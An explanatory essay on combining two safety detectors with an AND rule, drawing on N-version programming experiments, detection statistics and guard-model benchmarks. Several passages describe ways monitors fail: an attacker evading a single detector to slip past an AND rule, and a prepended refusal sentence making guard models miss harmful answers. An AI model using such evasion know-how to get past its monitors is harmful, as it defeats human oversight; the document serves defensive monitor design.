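A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If difficulty varies, an average pair errs together more often than p². When the first detector fires, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second is more likely to fire too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins that each have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both do so 26% of the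 time instead of 25%.

The joint false-flag rate, at which two detectors both flag a harmless input, rises much more than that when the difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs. Suppose a tenth of harmless inputs touch on a dangerous subject, each of these sets off one detector in ten, and no other harmless input sets off any. Each detector then has an average false-flag rate of 1%, and the joint rate is 0.1%. If the teams behave the same way but only 2% of harmless inputs cause trouble, each setting off half of all detectors, the individual rate is still 1% but the joint rate is 0.5%.

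Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how hard real inputs are, so they tried distributions of difficulty that they thought reasonable. In one, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, one program in ten fails on the hardest inputs, and a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Taking the majority answer of five programs then reduces failures by a factor of about 100, but the factor would be more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Two programs would fail together on about six inputs in a million, a 34-fold reduction, compared with about 4,900-fold under independence. Multiplying the programs' failure rates can therefore give a badly wrong estimate even when only one program in ten fails on the hardest inputs.

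The model describes an average over all the pairs that teams might build. A specific pair can do better or worse, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs might fail on entirely separate inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million radar scenes

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by asking 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with each other. They had 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

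Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Each answer consisted of 241 yes-or-no results, and a program failed on an input if it got any of them wrong. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000.

More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, large enough to reject independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

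Individual pairs varied enormously. Knight and Leveson list the failures that each Virginia program shared with each Irvine program, and four of those pairs show the range:

| Virginia program (failures) | Irvine program (failures) | Shared failures | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323) | No. 20 (936) | 323 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| No. 7 (71) | No. 12 (427) | 71 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
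| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 22 (9,656) | 52 | 22 | 0.006 |
| No. 6 (1,149) | No. 22 (9,656) | 15 | 11 | 0.001 |

The students who wrote programs 8 and 20 were on opposite sides of the United States, but program 20 failed on every input where program 8 failed. A rule that counted a failure only when both programs failed would therefore have removed none of program 8's failures. φ is only 0.59 because program 20 also failed on 613 other inputs. The failures of programs 6 and 22 were about as close to independent as a test on a million inputs can show.

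Some shared failures had an obvious cause. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this shared mistake made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson later wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs could also make them fail on the same input. Inspecting how two detectors work is therefore a poor substitute for running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

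Taking the majority answer of three programs lowered the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 0.4 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.01 in 10,000. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress the improvement over single programs as much as the shortfall from independence. They also note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the lower average doesn't guarantee that a particular trio will be reliable.

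### The dispute over the experiment

The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued in a series of papers that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They objected that students had written small programs as a class assignment, with no required development standards, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for safety-critical software. In their own experiment, teams wrote six versions of a program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

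Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA experiment had never tested for independence. They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that their experiment allowed more variety, because their specification described only what the program should do, while the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms. As for more testing, Leveson had taken part in another study, with eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. People who write tests may well overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

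Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if its programs make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their answers differed. This objection is reasonable for programs with complicated outputs, but it doesn't help an AND rule. A detector can be wrong about a harmless input only by flagging it, so two detectors that are both wrong always give the same answer.

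A NASA project involving four universities later produced 20 versions of another program. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analyzed them and, according to Knight and Leveson, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Kelly co-wrote the paper, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of one camp, but so did Knight, so it isn't a fully separate replication. Taking the majority vote of three versions cut the average failure rate from 60 to 2 in 10,000.

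The critics were right that experiments with students and short programs are weak evidence of the effect's size elsewhere, as Knight and Leveson had said in the original paper. There is much less reason to doubt that the effect exists, because in every controlled experiment Littlewood and colleagues knew of, several versions together were more reliable on average than one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that the question has become practical again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

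### Building detectors to differ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model both teams draw from the same population of programs, so both find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θA(x) and θB(x), and the joint rate for a random pair, with one program from each method, is

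pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance can be zero, and unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two methods can wrongly flag the same input as rarely as independent methods would, or even more rarely.

That is harder than it sounds. Suppose that 5% of harmless inputs are about chemistry, 5% are about hacking, and the rest never set off any detector. Detectors built with method A fire on 19% of the chemistry inputs and 1% of the hacking inputs, and those built with method B have the reverse rates. Each detector therefore fires on 1% of harmless inputs overall. Two detectors built with method A would have a joint rate of 0.181%. One of each would have a joint rate of 0.019%, which is nearly ten times lower but still about twice what independence would give. Although the two methods have trouble with different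 subjects, neither fires on the other 90% of inputs, and this overlap raises the covariance. To reach a joint rate of 0.01%, each detector would have to lower its rate on the other's difficult subject from 1% to about 0.5%.

Littlewood and colleagues report that this covariance was positive in calculations on Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs. They call the negative case rather contrived, and establishing it took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other. They doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative value in a real application. More modestly, two different methods should have a lower joint rate than one method used twice, provided that both are about equally good. If method B is much worse than A overall, two detectors built with A may still have the lower joint rate.

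### Testing a pair for independence

A rough test of whether two detectors err together takes little work. The first detector, with a 1% false-flag rate, runs on 10,000 harmless inputs and flags about 100. The second detector then runs on those 100. If it also has a 1% rate on the full 10,000 and its errors are independent of the first's, it should flag about one of them. If their errors are correlated, it should flag about 11 at φ = 0.1, 31 at φ = 0.3, and 50 at φ = 0.5. An independent pair would agree on four or more only about 2% of the time.

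The share that the second detector flags estimates the chance c, and the cut is 1/c. If it flags 11 of the 100, the best estimate is a 9-fold cut, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5-fold to 18-fold. If it flags none, c is probably below 3%, so the cut is probably at least 34-fold. Flagging none wouldn't prove that the detectors are independent, because a pair with a φ of 0.01, which has half the benefit of an independent pair, would also give that result about one time in seven.

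Harmful inputs must be excluded when measuring whether two detectors' false flags are independent. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) shows that two classifiers can err independently on each kind of input, yet the rate at which both err overall can differ from the product of their overall error rates. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs and miss 30% of harmful ones, with independent errors within each group. On a test set that is half harmful, their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.16. This correlation arises entirely because harmful inputs are harder to classify, and it doesn't affect how often both detectors flag a harmless input.

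The choice of harmless inputs matters just as much. If the difficult inputs are concentrated in a few subjects, such as chemistry and security, a pool with little work in those subjects will make the detectors look more independent than they are. Testing one subject at a time also hides the problem. Littlewood and colleagues show that two programs can be independent within every category of input and still fail together more often overall than independent programs would, because some categories are harder than others.

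### Proving a very low rate

Confirming a tiny joint rate takes far more data than detecting a large correlation. If the true rate is p, the chance of no joint false flags in n harmless inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless inputs with no joint false flags. For 99% confidence, n ≈ 4.6/p. Littlewood and colleagues state that a rate of one in 10,000 requires 46,000 trials without a failure, and report that engineers completed a test of that size on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

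Even three million inputs are usually too few to confirm a pair that only just meets the target. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, the pair would raise about three joint false flags on average, with only a 5% chance of raising none. A single joint false flag increases the requirement to about 4.7 million inputs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates required of life-critical software, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

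Running the detectors in sequence reduces the computation a test needs, but not the number of inputs. If each detector wrongly flags one harmless input in 1,000, the first will flag about 3,000 of the three million inputs, and only those need to go to the second. Reviewers then read only the inputs that both detectors flagged, but they have to read them carefully. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, the three million will include about 300 harmful ones, and mislabelling just one of those as harmless could distort the count of false flags.

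## What the AND rule costs in missed detections

The AND rule reduces false flags because either detector can stop a flag. For the same reason, it misses every harmful input that either detector misses. If the detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful inputs and their misses are independent, the pair misses

m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

If two detectors each have 90% recall and their misses are independent, both will flag only 81% of harmful inputs. In the earlier table for a million inputs, the pair kept all 90 true flags that one detector raised, but with independent misses it would keep 81.

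### Overlap helps on harmful inputs

If both detectors miss the same ten inputs, the pair misses ten and not twenty. The formula for joint false flags works here too, with recall in place of the false-flag rate and with φ₊ for the correlation on harmful inputs:

R₁₂ = R₁R₂ + φ₊√(R₁(1 − R₁)R₂(1 − R₂))

If two detectors each have 90% recall, requiring both to flag a case gives a recall of 81% when φ₊, the correlation between their flags on actual positives, is 0. Recall rises to 85.5% when φ₊ is 0.5 and 90% when it is 1. The lowest possible recall is 80%, which occurs when the detectors never miss the same case.

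How well a gravitational-wave observatory picks up a source depends on its orientation, so two observatories with the same orientation tend to catch and miss the same sources. In the simulations of *Detecting gravitational waves from inspiraling binaries* (2009), requiring two nearly aligned observatories to agree caught more signals than requiring two differently oriented ones to agree, at the same false-alarm rate. The differently oriented pair caught fewer signals than either observatory alone at the same thresholds, and only about as many at the same false-alarm rate.

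The ideal pair of detectors would therefore miss the same harmful inputs and falsely flag different harmless ones. A single φ for all inputs can't distinguish this pair from one with the opposite pattern, so developers have to measure the correlation separately for harmful and harmless inputs. Medical statisticians already separate the two. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, about tests for a disease of sheep, uses one covariance for infected animals and another for healthy ones. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a statistical test that can check whether either correlation is zero.

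Equal correlations on the two kinds of input don't cancel out. Suppose two detectors each have 90% recall and a 1% false-flag rate, and φ is 0.1 on both kinds of input. Their joint false-flag rate is about 11 times that of an independent pair, while their joint recall rises only from 81% to 81.9%.

Overlap can also make a cascade's second stage look better than it is. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second catches a larger share of the cases the first has caught than of cases in general. A developer who measures the second stage only on forwarded inputs will therefore overestimate its recall on inputs the first stage did not forward.

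### One detector with a stricter threshold

Raising a single detector's threshold to cut false flags also lowers its recall, so the fair comparison is between the pair and one detector at the same false-flag rate. A fall in recall from 90% to 81% doesn't by itself make the AND rule a bad choice.

Requiring a second detector to agree can increase total errors if the detectors' thresholds stay the same. Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, imagines two independent identity tests. The weak one wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, while the strong one makes each error once in 1,000 cases. Over 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. Accepting only people who pass both tests produces one false acceptance and 1,099 false rejections, 5.5 times as many errors as the strong test alone. Daugman's remedy is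 to loosen the weak test until it rejects few genuine users.

Tao and Veldhuis, in *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics*, choose both thresholds together. Assuming the two tests are independent, they look for the pair of false-accept rates whose product is the target and that gives the highest joint detection rate. The result is never worse than either test alone at the same target, because the search can set an unhelpful test to accept everyone. This guarantee requires accurate error rates for both tests.

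Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless inputs and on 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false flags and 75% recall. Requiring a second, independent detector of the same quality to agree at the same threshold lowers false flags to 0.01% and recall to 56%. A single detector strict enough to reach 0.01% false flags would catch only 24% of harmful inputs.

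If 1% false flags is acceptable, the pair can do better than 75%. Each detector can use a looser threshold of 1.28, which gives 10% false flags and 96% recall. Together they have 1% false flags and catch about 92%. Averaging the two scores and applying one threshold to the average does better still:

| Recall at 1% false flags | Independent scores | Scores correlated at 0.5 | Detectors always agree |
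|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| AND rule, both thresholds loosened | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Average of the two scores | 97% | 87% | 75% |

The middle column assumes the two detectors are equally correlated on harmless and harmful inputs. To keep the combined false-flag rate at 1%, each detector's own rate can then rise only to about 4.3%, rather than the 10% that independence would allow. A designer who wrongly assumed independence and set both to 10% would get a combined rate of about 3.2%. If the detectors always agree, the second adds nothing under any rule.

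Averaging works because independent noise partly cancels. The average of two scores has the same centers as one score, 0 and 3, but a standard deviation of only 0.71. With a correlation of 0.5, less of the noise cancels, and the standard deviation is 0.87.

### Why a likelihood ratio does best

In this example, no other rule can beat averaging. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), which shows that, for any limit on the false-flag rate, flagging the inputs whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold gives the highest possible recall. The likelihood ratio is how common a given pair of scores is among harmful inputs divided by how common it is among harmless ones.

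Suppose the monitor's false-flag rate must stay under a fixed limit. Flagging a pair of scores raises that rate, because some harmless inputs produce the pair, and also raises recall, because some harmful inputs do. The pair's likelihood ratio is the recall it adds divided by the false-flag rate it adds. The best plan is to flag the pairs with the highest likelihood ratios first and continue until the false-flag rate reaches the limit.

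For two independent scores x and y in the example above, the likelihood ratio is

e^(3(x + y) − 9)

The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a pair of scores is among harmful inputs than harmless ones, depends here only on the sum of the scores, so a threshold on the average is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio. The AND rule instead requires each score to pass its own threshold. With both thresholds at 1.28, it flags an input that scores 1.3 on each detector, although that pair is three times more common among harmless inputs. It doesn't flag an input that scores 4 on one detector and 1.2 on the other, although that pair is more than 700 times more common among harmful inputs.

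A hard AND is nearly the best rule when a low score from either detector almost proves the input is harmless, however high the other score is. The push-button receiver is an example, because one tone without the other is never a digit, no matter how loud it is. An AI monitor might come close to this if one detector flags dangerous subjects, the other flags requests for working instructions, and only the combination is harmful. AND also loses little when the detectors' scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, because there are then few intermediate scores to average.

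Tests in other fields also favor combining scores. *Studies of Biometric Fusion* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2006) compared eight methods on fingerprints and photographs from about 187,000 people, with false acceptances held at 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios was consistently the most accurate method. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the ratio directly, came close. Two of the other methods were an AND rule and an OR rule, and one did well while the other did badly. The main report lists AND as the one that did badly, but its appendix, *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, lists OR. Either way, AND was less accurate than multiplying the likelihood ratios.

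Mukhopadhyay, Sago and colleagues simulated two identical detectors side by side in *Detecting gravitational waves from inspiraling binaries with a network of detectors* (2006). At the same false-alarm rate, combining the detectors' data into one score caught roughly two to four times as many signals as requiring each detector to pass its own threshold. Averaging AI monitors' scores is unlikely to bring such a large gain, because the combined score in that study also used the phase of the waves, and a classifier's final score contains no equivalent information.

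### The case for AND anyway

The AND rule needs two thresholds and no model of how the scores relate, so there is less to get wrong. Tao and Veldhuis warn that flexible ways of combining scores can overfit a small training set. They also found that choosing thresholds as if the tests were independent often worked better on new data than modelling the dependence. Averaging is simple too. Ulery and colleagues tested a method that only rescales each score by its mean and standard deviation on a small sample of impostors and adds the results. It was less consistent than the best methods, but it did well on two fingerprints from the same person. Cunningham and colleagues found that equal weights were close to the best for averaging a probe and a classifier.

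A reviewer can also see why an AND monitor fired or didn't, because it fires only when both detectors pass their thresholds. This helps someone who has to justify blocking a customer, but it explains less if each detector is a neural network whose score nobody can account for. A monitor that adds scores can also show how much each detector contributed to the total.

The best argument for AND is that the two scores may not be comparable. A 0.9 from a probe and a 0.9 from a guard model can mean different things, and a detector can be good at separating harmful inputs from harmless ones but still be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest guard models it tested but have less reliable confidence scores. If one detector gives a harmless input a very high score, a simple average may flag it even though the other detector scores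 it as safe. An AND rule only checks whether each score is above its own threshold, so the scores don't need to be on the same scale.

However, developers can make scores comparable by replacing each one with the share of harmless inputs that score at least as high. They can then multiply the two shares. In Ulery and colleagues' tests, this method was nearly as accurate as the best methods, and it needs no harmful examples. Developers already need a pool of harmless inputs to set the thresholds for an AND rule, though estimating the shares well at the extremes takes more care.

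A stricter threshold doesn't help if a detector produces almost no intermediate scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1 for a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Limiting the model to 1% false flags left it with only about a tenth of its recall. Adding a second detector may be the only practical way to reduce such a detector's false flags. The monitor can still avoid a hard AND by applying a lower threshold to the second detector's score when the guard model fires and a higher one when it doesn't.

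### When a miss costs too much

All these comparisons hold the false-flag rate fixed. If a designer can instead say how much worse a miss is than a false flag, the cheapest rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows. With π again for the share of harmful inputs, the monitor should flag an input when its likelihood ratio exceeds

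((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)

*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chair–Varshney rule for combining detectors that only fire or stay silent. The rule is optimal if the detectors are independent on each kind of input and their error rates are known. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-flag rate contributes a likelihood ratio of 90 when it fires and about 0.1 when it doesn't. Multiplying the ratios for two such detectors gives 8,100 if both fire and about 9 if only one does.

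If one input in 10,000 is harmful, the AND rule is the best choice when a miss is between about 1.2 and 1,100 times as bad as a false flag. Above that range, the OR rule is better. Below it, flagging anything does more harm than good. If φ is 0.1 on both harmful and harmless inputs, agreement between the detectors is weaker evidence of harm, so the lower limit rises to about 13, but the upper limit stays the same.

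The upper limit depends heavily on how common harmful inputs are. If 2% of inputs are harmful, OR becomes the better rule once a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false flag. The same reasoning explains Daugman's result. When impostors and genuine users are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to follow the strong test and ignore the weak one.

How much harm a false flag does depends on what happens after it. If a flag suspends a customer's account, a false one does a lot of harm, and AND may be the right rule. If a flag only sends a conversation to a reviewer who has time to read it, a false one takes up a few minutes. A miss that helps someone build a chemical weapon is surely more than 1,100 times worse than that, so AND would be the wrong rule, at least with these thresholds.

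Misses are more likely with attackers than in an ordinary test set, because an attacker can get past an AND rule by evading just one detector. Under an OR rule, they must evade both. Averaging falls in between, because a high enough score from one detector can outweigh a low score from the other.

A monitor can also leave some cases undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that, given limits on both kinds of error, the rule with the fewest undecided cases uses two thresholds on the likelihood ratio and leaves cases between them undecided. Inputs that set off only one of two detectors are natural candidates for this middle group. In a similar test by Na, a guard model with well-calibrated scores left undecided the half of cases it was least confident about, and its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A person or a more expensive model then has to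 judge the undecided half.

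## What two detectors share when they share training data

Detectors with the same training data seem likely to flag many of the same harmless inputs. The shared data may be the same labelled examples, examples that one language model wrote or labelled, examples that follow one written policy, or the general text used to train a common base model. Each kind of sharing can make false flags coincide, and fixing one may leave the others in place.

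### What detectors can have in common

Two detectors share training data most directly when they learn from the same labelled examples, as when a developer trains a probe on data already collected for a classifier. Both detectors then learn from any wrong labels. If annotators marked a hundred innocent questions about lock-picking as harmful, both detectors learn to flag such questions. Gaps in the data also affect both detectors. If every training prompt that mentions explosives is harmful, neither detector has been trained to let through a quarry engineer's question about blasting.

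Two training sets with no examples in common can still have the same flaws if the same language models produced both. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which developers get harmless answers from a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from a model that hasn't. A detector can then score well in training by recognising which model's style an answer resembles. A harmless answer that resembles the non-refusing model's style could set off every detector trained this way. Two sets can also share flaws if developers use one language model to label both, because its mistakes end up in each.

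Two teams might each write and label all their own examples but follow the same policy. Suppose the policy bans instructions for making toxic gases and doesn't mention safety advice. Both teams may then label a warning about mixing bleach with other cleaners as harmful, and both detectors may learn to flag it. Such a flag follows the policy, so whether it counts as false is debatable, but it would probably seem false to the person asking about bleach. N-version programs have the same weakness, since they all follow one specification.

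Two guard models built on the same base model inherit its weaknesses. If the base model handles Polish slang badly, neither guard model can easily tell a joke from a threat written in it. But a good base model can also make up for gaps in the labelled examples, because it was already trained on a lot of text about the missing topics, such as quarries and cleaning products.

Sharing training data is different from reading the same input at run time. A toxicology student's question about ricin is hard for any detector, because little in the text separates the student from a poisoner. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe a related dependence between safeguards that protect one model. Three of the seven safeguards they study, a guard model and two probes, learn from data, while others, such as a system prompt that encourages refusal, don't. All seven work around the same protected model, so an input that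 makes that model behave unusually could mislead several of them together. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as an open question. If it does happen, new training data for the detectors may not help much.

### How to kill a process

Suppose a developer trains a guard model and a probe on the same 20,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. The word "kill" appears in 400 of the prompts, and 380 of those are harmful. The other 20 are about weeds, mosquitoes and video games, and none is about computers. If a programmer then asks how to kill a process that has stopped responding, both detectors may wrongly flag the question, because both were trained on data in which "kill" almost always appeared in harmful prompts.

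In the training set, 95% of prompts containing "kill" are harmful, so both detectors learn to treat the word as strong evidence of harm. When a programmer asks how to kill a process, the word "process" should lower the score, but no training example taught either detector to do that. Suppose the guard model gives the question a score of 0.8 and the probe gives it 0.7. If both thresholds are 0.5, both detectors fire and the AND rule flags the programmer.

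Training the probe on questions from users of a coding assistant, who often write about killing processes, would help more than checking the labels or splitting the set. Every label in this set is already correct. If the set were split at random to give each detector its own 10,000 prompts, each half would contain about 200 prompts with "kill", about 190 of them harmful, so both detectors would still learn to associate the word with harm.

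How much shared errors limit the benefit of requiring agreement depends on how often the prompts that cause them appear. Suppose 0.5% of the harmless prompts on a coding service are questions about killing processes, and both detectors flag all of them. If each detector has a false-flag rate of 1%, requiring both to agree can at most halve the false flags.

### Trigger words and refusal phrases

Real guard models react to words like "kill". *Safety Reconstructed* reports that WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Nvidia's NemoGuard wrongly flagged 20%. In another test, the researchers showed guard models each prompt a tenth at a time. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a single suspicious phrase appeared.

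They also used NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. It has 113 prompts for each number of trigger words. The table counts the false flags.

| Guard model | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
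| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 36 false flags, 25 are on prompts with three trigger words. This alone makes the guard models' errors overlap more than their overall rates suggest. If Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard made errors independently, their overall rates would predict 0.29 shared false flags across the 339 prompts. Doing the same calculation separately for each number of trigger words and adding the results gives 0.48, about 60% more. That corresponds to a φ of only about 0.02, but it leaves out any tendency of the two models to react to the same words in prompts with the same number of trigger words. The counts are also too small for more than a rough estimate.

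LLaDA-Guard, introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, is an exception. Its training data combines WildGuardMix, WildGuard's own training set, with another public set called Aegis 2.0. Most guard models learn to predict a one-word verdict, but LLaDA-Guard compares how well the words of a prompt fit the label "safe" with how well they fit "unsafe", so it has to account for the whole prompt. It flagged nothing on NotInject and 12% of PHTest, about half of WildGuard's rate. Sharing training data therefore doesn't necessarily make two detectors rely equally on the same cues, although the two models also have different base models, which could explain some of the difference. A lower rate also doesn't prove that the errors are different, since WildGuard might flag every PHTest prompt that LLaDA-Guard flags.

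A harmful question can lead a guard model to flag a harmless answer. In one experiment, guard models were told to judge only the answer in 250 harmless responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. A monitor that requires Qwen3Guard and WildGuard to agree could therefore easily flag a harmless answer to a harmful question.

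Feng and colleagues come closest to tracing a cue to particular training sets, though they studied missed harm, not false flags. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful", as are more than 99% of refusals in GR-Train, the training set of the GuardReasoner models. A guard model could learn from this that an apology makes an answer harmless, even if instructions for a crime follow it. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 extra safe answers that respond to harmful prompts in more varied ways, such as by explaining the danger or suggesting something else.

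The researchers added one sentence to the start of each of 282 harmful answers. The sentence was either one of three refusals or one of three controls, such as a statement about the capital of France. For each type, they counted the answers for which at least one of the three sentences turned a correct flag into a miss.

| Guard model | Training data | Flags lost to a refusal | Flags lost to a control |
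|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The guard models' results group by training set, as they would if the models had learned the cue from the data. But there are only five models, and they differ in other ways. A stronger test would train the same model twice, once with the lopsided refusals and once without. Feng and colleagues also don't report whether different guard models misclassified the same answers. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data isn't public, showed the effect too.

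Under an AND rule, a shared cue that hides harm from both detectors does less damage than one that triggers both, because a miss by one detector is already enough to lose the flag. The study is still relevant because a cue for harm could spread through a training set in the same way. In the study, disabling between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components of seven guard models reduced the average loss from 16.4% to 3.4% and hardly changed performance on ordinary answers. A developer who knew which cue two detectors shared might be able to remove it from one of them this way, without collecting new data.

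### Do models with a common origin err together?

There is much more evidence on language models answering exam questions than on guard models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, which had 71 models, and 42% of the time on the other, which had 349. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

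On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Pairs of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so most of the agreement above chance has some other source. That source could be the web text that nearly all these models learn from, or some wrong answers could be easy to mistake for right ones. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the best model from each of two vendors may not make two detectors independent.

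This measure has a serious limitation for AND rules. It only includes questions that both models got wrong, so it can't show how often both are wrong on the same question, which is all that matters for detectors.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to comparing detector scores. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and measured how far each rating was from a human's. Between models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation must come from the human ratings, since an overly harsh human makes every model look generous. If two detectors' scores on harmless inputs followed bell curves with that correlation, and each detector's threshold were set for 1% false flags, requiring both to agree would cut false flags about 4.5-fold.

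*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) measured φ between models' right and wrong answers on 500 calculation problems. For pairs drawn from five models, φ ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. *The ORCA Benchmark* presents this as good news for combining models, since no pair failed on exactly the same problems. But if two detectors had a φ in that range on harmless inputs, requiring them to agree would cut false flags by at most 1.5-fold to 2.6-fold, because the cut cannot exceed 1/φ.

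AI agents also fail together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions, and both failed on 36.3%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on only 14.6%. These figures imply an odds ratio of nearly 800, which matches the ratio reported for agents that work in sequence, so some of the second agent's failures may come from bad work that the first handed over. Agents from different vendors working in parallel are a fairer comparison, and the odds of one failing were still about 18 times higher when the other had failed. With an odds ratio of 18, two detectors that each have a 1% false-flag rate would have a joint rate of about 0.14%, roughly a seventh of the rate for either detector alone.

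Company names are a crude guide to how different two models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure the difference from the models' writing. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed each pair of models' answers both separately and together. Answers that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. After correcting for how often each character appears, they compared the result with the pair's shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks.

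Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216. A chance-corrected score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. Differences in the answers' meaning had almost no effect on their own. A developer could use this method to choose between candidate base models, but running both finished detectors on harmless inputs would be more direct.

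### Errors that come from the test

Some of these shared errors may come from how researchers test the models rather than from what the models learned. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. When one model answered the same questions many times, such groups appeared only if all the questions in a round shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt.

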